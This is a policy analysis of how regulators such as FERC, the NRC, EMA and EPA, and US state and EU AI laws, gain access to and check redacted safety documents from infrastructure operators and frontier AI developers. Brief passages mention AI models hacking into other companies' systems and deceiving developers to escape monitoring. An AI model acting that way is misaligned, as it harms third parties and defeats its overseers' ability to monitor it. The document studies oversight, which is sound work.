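FERC began restricting access to engineering drawings and similar records soon after the 2001 attacks, and Congress passed a law protecting grid information in 2015. Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) includes details that would help someone plan an attack, such as a computer model showing which power lines would overload if a particular substation failed, but not the mere location of a power line.

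Companies that run high-voltage transmission lines must file such models every year. When a filing contains CEII, the company marks the sensitive passages, explains why they qualify, and supplies a public version without them. FERC has both versions, so its staff can judge whether each redaction is justified. FERC can reject the company's claim after giving notice. A designation lasts at most five years unless FERC renews it.

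Outsiders can apply to see the withheld material. For example, a researcher who studies blackouts would explain why she needs the model and sign a non-disclosure agreement. FERC would tell the company, give it at least five business days to object, and weigh her need against the sensitivity of the information. This option lies between showing a document only to officials and publishing it. Supervised reading rooms, where the public can see some data on chemical hazards, are another middle option. Access by application would suit some redacted AI safety results, which academics may be better able to criticise than a small regulator.

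The 2015 law requires FERC to discipline staff who knowingly and wilfully disclose CEII without authority, but it doesn't create a new crime. An outsider who breaks a non-disclosure agreement can lose access and may face legal action. These penalties are milder than the ones for PCII, although the material can be just as useful to an attacker.

CEII status limits who can see a document, but FERC can still act on its contents. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body under FERC's oversight, writes and enforces security standards for the grid. Its regional auditors can demand proof that a utility controls who logs in to its systems, though they often read the most sensitive evidence at the utility's site. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

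The public learns little about these penalties. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security standards and withheld the company's name. Journalists soon reported that it was Duke Energy. That August, staff at FERC and NERC proposed to publish the name of each violator, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty. Utilities objected that this would direct attackers towards companies with weak security. In September 2020 the staff dropped the proposal and decided to treat the entire penalty filing as CEII.

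The utilities' argument is much less persuasive once the company has fixed the weakness. The regulator could have protected the grid by delaying the notice until repairs were finished, and customers would still have learned which company had failed. Compulsory access gives officials the power to enforce the rules, but under the present arrangement outsiders can't judge how strictly they use it, because they can't compare the offences with the penalties.

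### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators see daily operations more closely than other infrastructure regulators do. The NRC must approve each plant's security plan. Details such as guard positions, alarm layouts and the response to an attack are Safeguards Information. To read them, a person generally needs a work-related reason and must pass a background check that includes fingerprinting and a search of FBI criminal records.

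The duty of secrecy covers everyone who holds the information, including the company that wrote it. A plant can therefore be fined if its own manager stores the plan carelessly. A wilful breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person meant to harm the United States. PCII rules, by contrast, let companies do what they like with their own originals.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at operating plants. It began in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted. A site normally has at least two inspectors. Each can stay for up to seven years, a limit meant to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. The company provides their office and must give them the same freedom of movement as its regular employees. Workers are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector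 is on the way.

Much of a resident inspector's work starts with the plant's corrective action programme, where workers record faults such as leaking valves and missed tests. Inspectors read the new entries daily. If a worker reports a vibrating pump, the inspector can look at it, talk to the mechanic, and check a month later whether the repair worked. The equivalent at an AI developer would be daily access to the internal system where engineers report failed monitors and unexpected model behaviour.

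The NRC promotes honest entries in that list without giving up enforcement. Licensees must give the agency information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. If a plant finds a minor violation itself, records it and fixes it, the NRC usually doesn't issue a formal citation. A worker who reports a missed test is therefore less likely to get the company into trouble than one who hides it, and the NRC can still punish a serious or repeated failure.

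Inspectors can also test a plant's defences rather than rely on its description of them. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get past the guards and reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. The NRC reports on these exercises to Congress each year and publishes a version for the public. It publishes most inspection reports on reactor safety in full. For security findings, it withholds the details and discloses only whether the problem was above the lowest grade of significance, which gives nearby residents some information without helping an intruder.

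Even resident inspectors can miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years while inspectors worked at the site. A few months before the discovery, the operator had misled the NRC about the company's own checks of the lid to put off a shutdown. In 2006, it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC had the power to examine the lid itself but relied on the company's answers, and the written record of those answers was useful only after the damage had occurred.

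The NRC may now inspect less. An executive order of May 2025 required it to revise its oversight and security rules within 18 months to remove unnecessary burdens.

### Critical Mass and the industry's private safety reports

The nuclear industry also produces safety information that the NRC chose not to demand. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to study accidents and near misses and share the lessons with them. Its reports drew on frank conversations with plant staff about their mistakes. In the early 1980s INPO began giving the NRC copies of these reports, on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent.

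In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, requested the reports under FOIA. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which covers "commercial or financial information" that comes from outside the government and is "privileged or confidential". Whether the NRC could withhold the reports then depended on the meaning of "confidential".

The leading case was *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*, which the federal appeals court in Washington had decided in 1974. Under its test, information was confidential if disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. INPO had no competitors in the usual sense, so the dispute centred on the first condition. The NRC and INPO argued that plant staff would speak less openly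 if their words might become public. Critical Mass replied that the NRC had the legal power to compel the reports, so it would never have to go without them.

The trial judge ruled twice for the NRC, and each time a panel of three appeals judges sent the case back. In 1992 the full appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. It kept the *National Parks* test for information that a company has to provide. For information provided voluntarily, it adopted an easier test, under which the material is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The agency must prove that custom, and INPO's practice of sharing its reports only within a restricted circle was enough to prove it.

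The majority reasoned that publishing compulsory filings may reduce their quality but does little to reduce their number, because companies have to keep submitting them. Companies might stop submitting voluntary reports, however, if the agency published them. The majority also refused to treat the reports as compulsory merely because the NRC could have demanded them. In its view, FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public.

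This gives an agency a reason to request a document instead of ordering a company to provide it, because the company can more easily keep a voluntary answer secret. Critical Mass warned that agencies and industries could collude to exploit the difference, but the majority saw no evidence of it. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, would have kept the older test for all information, so that a court could examine the harm from disclosure instead of deferring to the supplier's usual practice.

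Candour matters here as it does in bank examinations, but the ruling protected the reports without any measurement of how much publishing them would reduce it. An industry can also make almost anything "customarily" private by never releasing it. Many AI developers' internal safety reports would easily pass this test.

### Argus Leader and compulsory filings

The Supreme Court largely removed the difference between voluntarily submitted and compulsorily submitted information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. After a trial, a judge found that publication would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over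 the case.

The Court voted six to three to reject the requirement of substantial competitive harm because it found no such requirement in the statute's text. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would have required some genuine harm to the owner's commercial interests. He warned that companies could otherwise hide information from the public just by choosing to keep it private.

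INPO's reports would also be confidential under this standard, since INPO kept them private and the NRC had promised secrecy. The larger change is for documents that companies must submit by law. An AI developer required to give a federal agency an unredacted safety report could now resist a FOIA request on much the same basis as one that had volunteered it. The 2016 requirement that agencies foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record would still apply. That requirement did not cover the newspaper's request, which predated it, and lower courts have since disagreed about what kind of harm counts.

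*Argus Leader* therefore weakens one argument for voluntary schemes. In 1992, a federal agency that wanted to keep a company's information from the public was in a stronger legal position if the company had submitted it voluntarily. An agency can now demand the same information, keep it confidential and retain the power to enforce. Voluntary schemes like PCII still protect companies, but mainly from the regulator itself and from people who might sue them.

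### A duty to report with limits on punishment

In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), Congress tried to make companies report cyberattacks and do so candidly. The government had historically relied on voluntary reports. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to two major attacks, one that spread through SolarWinds software and another that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. Under the act, covered companies will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

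The duty has not yet taken effect. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish them, and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the duty takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and companies that report voluntarily can ask for PCII protection.

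The text of the final rule is not public. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), Wiley, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, lists what they may still want to contest, including which companies and incidents the rule covers and how it fits with other reporting duties. The act itself contains the main confidentiality terms, so CISA cannot drop them from the rule.

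Reports submitted under CIRCIA will be exempt from FOIA and state disclosure laws, and nobody will be able to use them as evidence in court. CISA will share them with the federal agencies responsible for each industry, but must conceal the victim's identity before passing information to outsiders. CIRCIA doesn't make leaking a report a specific crime, so punishment would depend on general laws such as the one against disclosing trade secrets.

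The act also bars federal, state and local governments from using information obtained solely through a report to CISA to regulate or penalise the company that sent it. The bar does not apply to regulators that accept the CISA report in place of one they would otherwise require. Agencies may still use reports to develop general cybersecurity rules, and a regulator that learns the same facts from its own inspection can act on them.

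A company that stays silent loses much of this protection. Suppose ransomware hits two pipeline operators with equally poor security, and both are required to report it within 72 hours. The first reports on time, and its regulator can't use the report as grounds for a fine. The second doesn't report, but CISA hears about the attack and asks the company for information. If the company hasn't answered adequately after 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena. CISA may pass the response to regulators or prosecutors, who can use it against the company.

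The same bargain could encourage AI developers to report failures such as Anthropic's exchanges that ran without biological-weapons filters. But the victim of a cyberattack usually wants to fix the vulnerability as much as the government does. An AI developer may have less reason to fix a failure, because the danger may be to other people and the repair may delay a product or make it less useful. A regulator that agreed not to fine a developer for reporting a missing filter would still need the power to make the developer turn the filter on.

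## What AI safety laws let officials see behind a redaction

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact parts. None of the laws names an official who may read the redacted passages. By contrast, developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise to show their main safety report, almost always in full, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models.

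California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

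The table compares the main terms. The last column combines the Code with the EU AI Act, the binding law that the Code helps developers follow.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
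| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, legal duties | The same | The same | For the AI Office's copy, national security law only; for public summaries, commercial secrets and the protection of safeguards |
| Must the developer explain it? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | The same | No such duty for public summaries |
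| How long it keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | Five years; for audit reports, while the model is deployed plus five years | At least ten years |
| Official who may demand the full text | None named | None named, but the new office can make further reporting rules | None named; private auditors can see it | The AI Office |
| Sent in confidence without a request | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | The same as New York | The full report by the model's release; serious incidents |
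| What the public gets later | Anonymous, pooled incident data each year from January 2027 | A yearly report from January 2028 | A yearly report from January 2029; redacted audit reports | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |

### What developers may remove

The redaction clauses in the three state laws are nearly identical. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces SB 53 in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under SB 53, a redaction must be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, and the developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" unless the description would itself reveal the secret. A note such as "redacted for intellectual property protection" gives a justification but hardly describes the character of the missing text. A note such as "two test results, removed because they show which attacks succeed" would provide both.

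The statute allows redactions only on the grounds it lists, whereas Anthropic's own list of grounds is explicitly open-ended. The statutory list does not include embarrassment, and it covers privacy only where another law protects it. A developer that removed too much would arguably have failed to publish a compliant document, for which California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. But to prove the case, the Attorney General would need to know what the developer had removed.

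Developers can also avoid the redaction clause by leaving details out instead of blacking them out. SB 53 makes a large developer publish its safety framework, but for each new model it requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. If the developer whose safeguards blocked 33 of 34 attacks publishes a sentence with the numbers blacked out, it must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. Neither duty applies if it writes that the safeguards "performed well in testing", because it has redacted nothing. The vaguer sentence gives readers less information and doesn't show them that a number is missing.

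The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this somewhat, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and "performed well" would probably qualify.

### Whether a duty to keep the text lets officials read it

The state laws require developers to keep redacted information for five years, but SB 53 doesn't say who may ask for it. The law gives neither the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, nor the Attorney General, who enforces the law, an express power to demand the unredacted copy. New York's clause is the same. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Illinois act as giving no state body, including the emergency management agency, an explicit right to see unredacted reports.

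The duty to keep the unredacted text preserves evidence that officials might obtain under other laws. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department subpoena records when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction. The state's supreme court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that department heads can issue these subpoenas before any lawsuit is filed, if the demand is reasonably specific and relevant to an authorised inquiry. California's Attorney General could therefore probably subpoena an unredacted framework to check whether a developer had complied with SB 53. New York's Attorney General has a similar power when investigating repeated illegal acts by a business.

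A subpoena is a poor substitute for the routine access that bank examiners have. The Attorney General has to open an investigation and assign lawyers to it, and the developer can challenge the demand in court. The officials who read the incident reports can't issue a subpoena on the Attorney General's behalf. A well-redacted document also gives little reason to open an investigation. The most likely prompt is a tip from an employee. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and their tip could identify the redacted passage worth reading.

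The secrecy provisions of SB 53 also suggest that the legislature didn't expect officials to hold unredacted frameworks. The law exempts incident reports, reports on risks from internal use, and employees' disclosures from public-records requests, but not frameworks. An Attorney General who obtained an unredacted framework would have to rely on California's general exemptions for investigative files and trade secrets to keep it secret.

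The equivalent provisions in Illinois are harder to make sense of. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the private auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends it to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either office may also request access to the report, but only "with redactions", so the request adds almost nothing to what they already have.

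Yet the same act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" those two offices, along with the auditor's notes and working papers. The drafters may have expected developers to volunteer these documents, or the Attorney General to subpoena them. The exemption protects documents the offices already hold but gives them no right to obtain any. An auditor hired by the developer can therefore read text that the officials enforcing the law have no express right to see.

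### The access rights that earlier texts contained

Legislators in California and New York had previously approved bills that gave officials a clear right to see unredacted documents. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol while the model was available and for five years afterward. They had to publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and give the Attorney General access to the unredacted one on request. The same terms applied to the yearly audit report. Both documents would have been exempt from public-records requests.

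SB 1047 required developers to "transmit" the redacted protocol but only to "grant" access to the full one. A developer might therefore have met the second duty by letting officials read the full text on its own premises without taking a copy, which would have reduced the risk of leaks from a state office.

New York's 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), similarly let the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services see the safety protocol on request, with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". Developers could have cited trade secrecy to withhold a passage from the public, but not from these two offices.

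These texts make it hard to argue that the enacted laws contain an implied right of access. Both earlier texts included a duty to keep the unredacted copy and a separate duty to show it to named officials. The enacted laws kept only the first. A court interpreting the five-year rule would probably conclude that legislators knew how to write an access right and chose not to.

The reasons for leaving it out are less clear. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his main complaint was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He didn't object to the Attorney General's access. In New York, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* connects the move from the Attorney General to a new office with a wish to match California's law. Industry pressure may also have contributed.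 The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by companies, though this is only suggestive about access.

California also considered a compromise. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, with the auditor sending the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. The summary would have given the office an outsider's view of whether the developer was following its own rules, though it wouldn't have let the Attorney General read redacted passages. Legislators removed that requirement too.

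The loss of two other requirements may matter as much as the loss of the access right. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text both required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. An official could have checked the published claim against those records, which is a better test of its truth than reading the hidden part of the claim. Both texts also covered a wider range of incidents. They required a report within 72 hours if a critical failure of technical or administrative controls demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

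### What officials receive without asking

The state laws give officials two kinds of confidential information rather than unredacted documents. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of models, which the developer normally sends every three months. The developer again decides what is important enough to include. In California it can also choose a different schedule if that schedule is reasonable, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to a change.

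Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". In California they have 15 days after discovering one. In New York and Illinois they have 72 hours once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The required report is brief, with the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a short description. All three states' reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use. Unlike the federal rules on reporting cyberattacks, SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that sent it.

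The laws define an incident narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

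Many failures that a safety official would want to know about fall outside this definition. Anthropic's 133 million exchanges without biological-weapons filters probably do, since no known injury resulted and no model deceived anybody. The cases in which its models broke into other companies' systems come closer to meeting it, but on the public facts they would qualify only if they involved the required kind of deception. The filter gap would have been much more likely to count under SB 1047, as a failure of controls. In such a case, a developer may still have violated SB 53 by not following its own framework, but it has no duty to report the violation.

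New York's new office could close some of these gaps. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Developers must already publish their frameworks, so sending the office the redacted version would achieve very little. The clause makes more sense if it lets the office require the unredacted version. The office could also argue that the act permits redactions only when a developer "publishes" a document, and that sending one to a regulator isn't publishing it. A developer would reply that legislators had just deleted an explicit access right and couldn't have meant to let an agency restore it by rule. The office's argument is reasonable,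 but an amendment would be safer.

The regulator would also need to protect what it received. New York exempts incident reports from public-records requests but has no specific exemption for frameworks. It also exempts reports on internal use, but that exemption cites the wrong section of the act, apparently because the drafters copied California's structure and then moved the reporting duty to a different section. A court would probably correct the mistake, but a company about to send its most sensitive assessment might not want to rely on that.

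The public will get little of this information. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. With so few frontier developers, the office might receive only one or two incident reports in a year, and officials may struggle to describe them usefully without revealing the company. The law doesn't require the office to say whether redactions were justified, and the office couldn't do so without the unredacted copies. New York's office has more freedom to comment because its report may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, subject to the same protection for trade secrets and security.

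These dates also mean that official accounts of how the laws work will be slow to appear. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but its first yearly report was not yet due. New York's office had not begun receiving mandatory reports, and the Illinois audit requirement would not take effect for more than a year.

Federal law could change the arrangement before then. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the incident reports sent to federal authorities, and Illinois would accept a federal scheme only if it included comparable audits. None of the three states requires the federal scheme to let an official read redacted text, so a state could accept one that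 kept the present gap.

### The fuller report that Europe requires

Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the regulator receives the full text and the public receives a summary. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has developers prepare a Model Report for each model that could pose large-scale risks and give the AI Office access to it by the time they release the model. They may redact only what national security law requires them to. An American developer might therefore have to withhold the results of classified tests on nuclear weapons, but it would have to leave trade secrets in.

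The report must contain much more than the material redacted from a public document. The developer must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and say what would invalidate that justification. It must also provide all evaluation results relevant to those risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If outside evaluators took part, the developer must include their available reports, subject to existing confidentiality duties.

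For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In the example of the 34 attacks, the AI Office would learn that one attack had succeeded and could read five of the exchanges. Five samples show what the test was like but are a weak check on the scoring. If staff had wrongly scored 10% of the runs in a large test, five random samples would include at least one error only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The Code therefore lets the AI Office ask for a "sufficiently large" number of further samples. The developer still selects the samples, so the office must trust that they are random or look at the logs itself.

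A developer must also update the report when something materially undermines the safety case, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new capability, and must provide the update within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, it must normally provide an update every six months even without such an event.

The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, and it may not receive the report until release day. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim version that day and the rest up to 15 business days later. Officials might therefore find a flaw in the safety case after millions of people have started using the model.

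The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission can use its legal powers to demand documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate chapter of the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to produce technical documentation, keep it for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request.

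The Code covers more kinds of incident than the American laws do. Signatories have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model count even if nobody dies. If a model hacked into another company's systems, the incident would be much more likely to qualify under the Code than under California's law.

### How Europe protects the information

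Article 78 of the AI Act governs how officials handle the material they receive. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the Act as dividing information by audience. Authorities receive the most sensitive material in confidence, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar division for internal models, but under the Act the legislature sets the division and the developer has less room to change it.

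Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion rule limits what a hacker could steal, but it could also weaken supervision. For example, an official would need old reports to check whether a developer's claims have become less cautious over three years. To keep them, the AI Office would have to argue that such comparisons are part of the purpose for which it obtained the reports.

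A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because regulators must meet a strict test of necessity while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence and often obstruct access just by making the claim. The criticism has some force for disputed requests, such as a demand for raw logs, because the act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and lawyers could argue over each file. It applies less to the Model Report, which signatories have promised to provide without a request. The article also protects trade secrets once the regulator has them, which is a reason to trust the regulator with them, and it doesn't list trade secrecy as a ground for refusing to hand them over.

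The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. A US regulator might in principle use such an agreement to get information that its own law doesn't let it demand from a company in its state.

European readers don't necessarily see more than American ones. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, without having to mark each removal. SB 53 is better for the public here because it requires developers to explain redactions. A law could easily combine the two by requiring visible, explained redactions in the public version, as California does, and a full copy for the regulator, as Europe does.

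### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

Adding SB 1047's access clause to the state laws would let officials read the redacted text but would do little to help them check whether it was true. Some scholars therefore want governments to supervise frontier developers continuously. Peter Wills, in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues that officials should have broad access to non-public information and discretion to act on it. In 2026, Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, also proposed bank supervision as a model for AI.

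The main argument for this approach is that the technology changes quickly. A detailed rule about filters may be out of date before it takes effect, and a rule that only requires developers to follow their own frameworks lets each company set its own standard. A supervisor could instead promptly ask how a developer labels its traffic, discover that contractors' exchanges bypass a filter, and set a deadline for fixing it. Under SB 53, officials might not learn of the problem, and the Attorney General's main remedy would be a penalty afterwards.

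New York has the beginnings of such a system, since the department that will run the RAISE Act already employs examiners. Its AI office will register large developers, collect their reports and charge them for its costs, which could give the companies some influence over it. But the act doesn't give the office most of a bank examiner's usual powers, such as inspecting a developer's records or ordering the developer to correct a fault.

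One objection to the banking model is that governments have less leverage over AI developers than over banks. Banks accept intrusive supervision partly because they need a charter and deposit insurance, and an agency can restrict or withdraw both. In New York and Illinois, a large AI developer that operates without filing its registration statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. A supervisor would need something stronger, such as the power to delay a release. Europe's power to order a recall shows that a legislature can create such leverage without offering a benefit like deposit insurance.

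It is also unclear what an AI supervisor would measure. Bank examiners can compare a loan's grade with whether the borrower repays, and they have records of thousands of failed banks. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to show which warning signs matter, and experts disagree about what a good test result proves. A rating from 1 to 5 might look more precise than the evidence behind it. This is a strong objection to copying bank ratings but a weaker one to examination itself, because an official can find that a filter is switched off without knowing what leads to a catastrophe.

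Critics of discretion worry that a supervisor who can press a company in private could use safety as a pretext for changing how a model answers political questions, and that the public might never find out. Banks made a similar complaint about examiners who cited reputation risk. An AI law could reduce the danger by limiting supervisors to severe risks, requiring written reasons for each demand, and giving developers an independent appeal. But a developer that wanted to delay a repair could use any of these limits to dispute the demand.

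Frequent inspection might also reduce candour, because engineers who expect an official to read every internal message may stop putting their doubts in writing. SB 53 avoids this problem mainly because its lighter demands don't involve officials reading those messages. A better solution is the NRC's practice of treating minor faults leniently when a nuclear plant records and fixes them. An AI regulator could do the same and keep its right to inspect.

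Finally, a team that studies one company at a time may miss a weakness that several share. If three developers used the same method to detect deception and the method stopped working on newer models, each team might see a few odd results and dismiss them. Bank regulators added tests of the whole system after the 2008 crisis for a similar reason. An AI supervisor would need to compare the confidential files of rival companies, so its staff would hold the secrets that those companies most want to keep from one another.

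## How a regulator checks redacted material, and how well examination works

An official who obtains an unredacted safety document still has to check whether the developer had good reason to redact parts of it and whether those parts are accurate. The state AI laws set out no procedure for this. Regulators of medicines, chemicals, listed companies and banks already do most of the work that such checks would involve, and their practice suggests the seven steps in the table.

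| Step | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the full text is the one the developer redacted | None directly, but every later answer depends on it |
| Test each redaction against its stated ground | Is the redaction justified? |
| Compare the hidden text with the public claims | Does the hidden text support the public claim? |
| Trace the claims to raw records | Is the hidden text true? |
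| Interview staff | Is the hidden text true? |
| Rerun a sample of the tests | Is the hidden text true? |
| Record the result | All three, for later officials and, in part, the public |

### Comparing the full and public versions

Safety reports go through many drafts, so the official must first confirm that the developer has supplied the right one. A later draft might contain a corrected figure in a passage that is redacted in the public version. The official can delete the marked passages from the full copy and use software to check that the rest matches the public version word for word. A digital fingerprint of the full text, filed on the day of publication, would strengthen the check. The developer should also declare that the copy is complete, so that supplying a doctored one would be a false statement to the regulator.

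The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks for such a declaration. It publishes the clinical reports that drug companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine in the EU, but first the companies propose redactions and EMA decides whether to accept each one. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018), 14 of the first 54 packages failed an initial check, and the companies had to resubmit them. The most common fault was misnamed files, but some packages lacked the declaration, and in others the company had wrongly removed pages.

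The official tests the stated reason for a redaction by asking what harm publication would do and whether the information is already public. In the first year, drug companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, of which EMA accepted 109 and rejected 345. In 172 of the rejected cases the information was already public, and in 216 the company had not justified its request well enough (some failed on both counts). The accepted redactions covered information such as laboratory methods, manufacturing details and future development plans, and affected 134 of 1.3 million pages.

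A rejection for poor justification doesn't prove that the information was harmless, since the company may just have argued badly. Companies may have learned from the reviews to propose fewer redactions. *Transparency*, Quigley's 2023 presentation for EMA, reports that companies proposed commercial redactions in 7 of 46 Covid-19 applications published in 2022, compared with 28 of the first 54 packages. Covid-19 products attracted unusual public interest, which may explain some of the fall.

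The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks only a sample of many kinds of confidentiality claim. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a chemical company can claim that parts of a filing are confidential business information (CBI). The agency must review claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims, which it selects by taking every fourth submission that contains one. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 10,693 final decisions by April 2025, and in about 39% of them the agency rejected some or all of the company's claims. Another 17,364 cases were still under review, although the law sets a 90-day limit for the reviews it requires. An AI regulator with too few staff could build up a similar backlog.

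EMA and EPA found that companies often ask for more secrecy than they can justify, but these figures don't predict how many AI redactions a regulator would reject. METR, for example, found the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report broadly reasonable.

The official then compares the redacted text with the developer's public claims. For the developer whose safeguards blocked 33 of 34 attacks, this means checking the redacted numbers against every public description of the safeguards, including blog posts and statements to customers.

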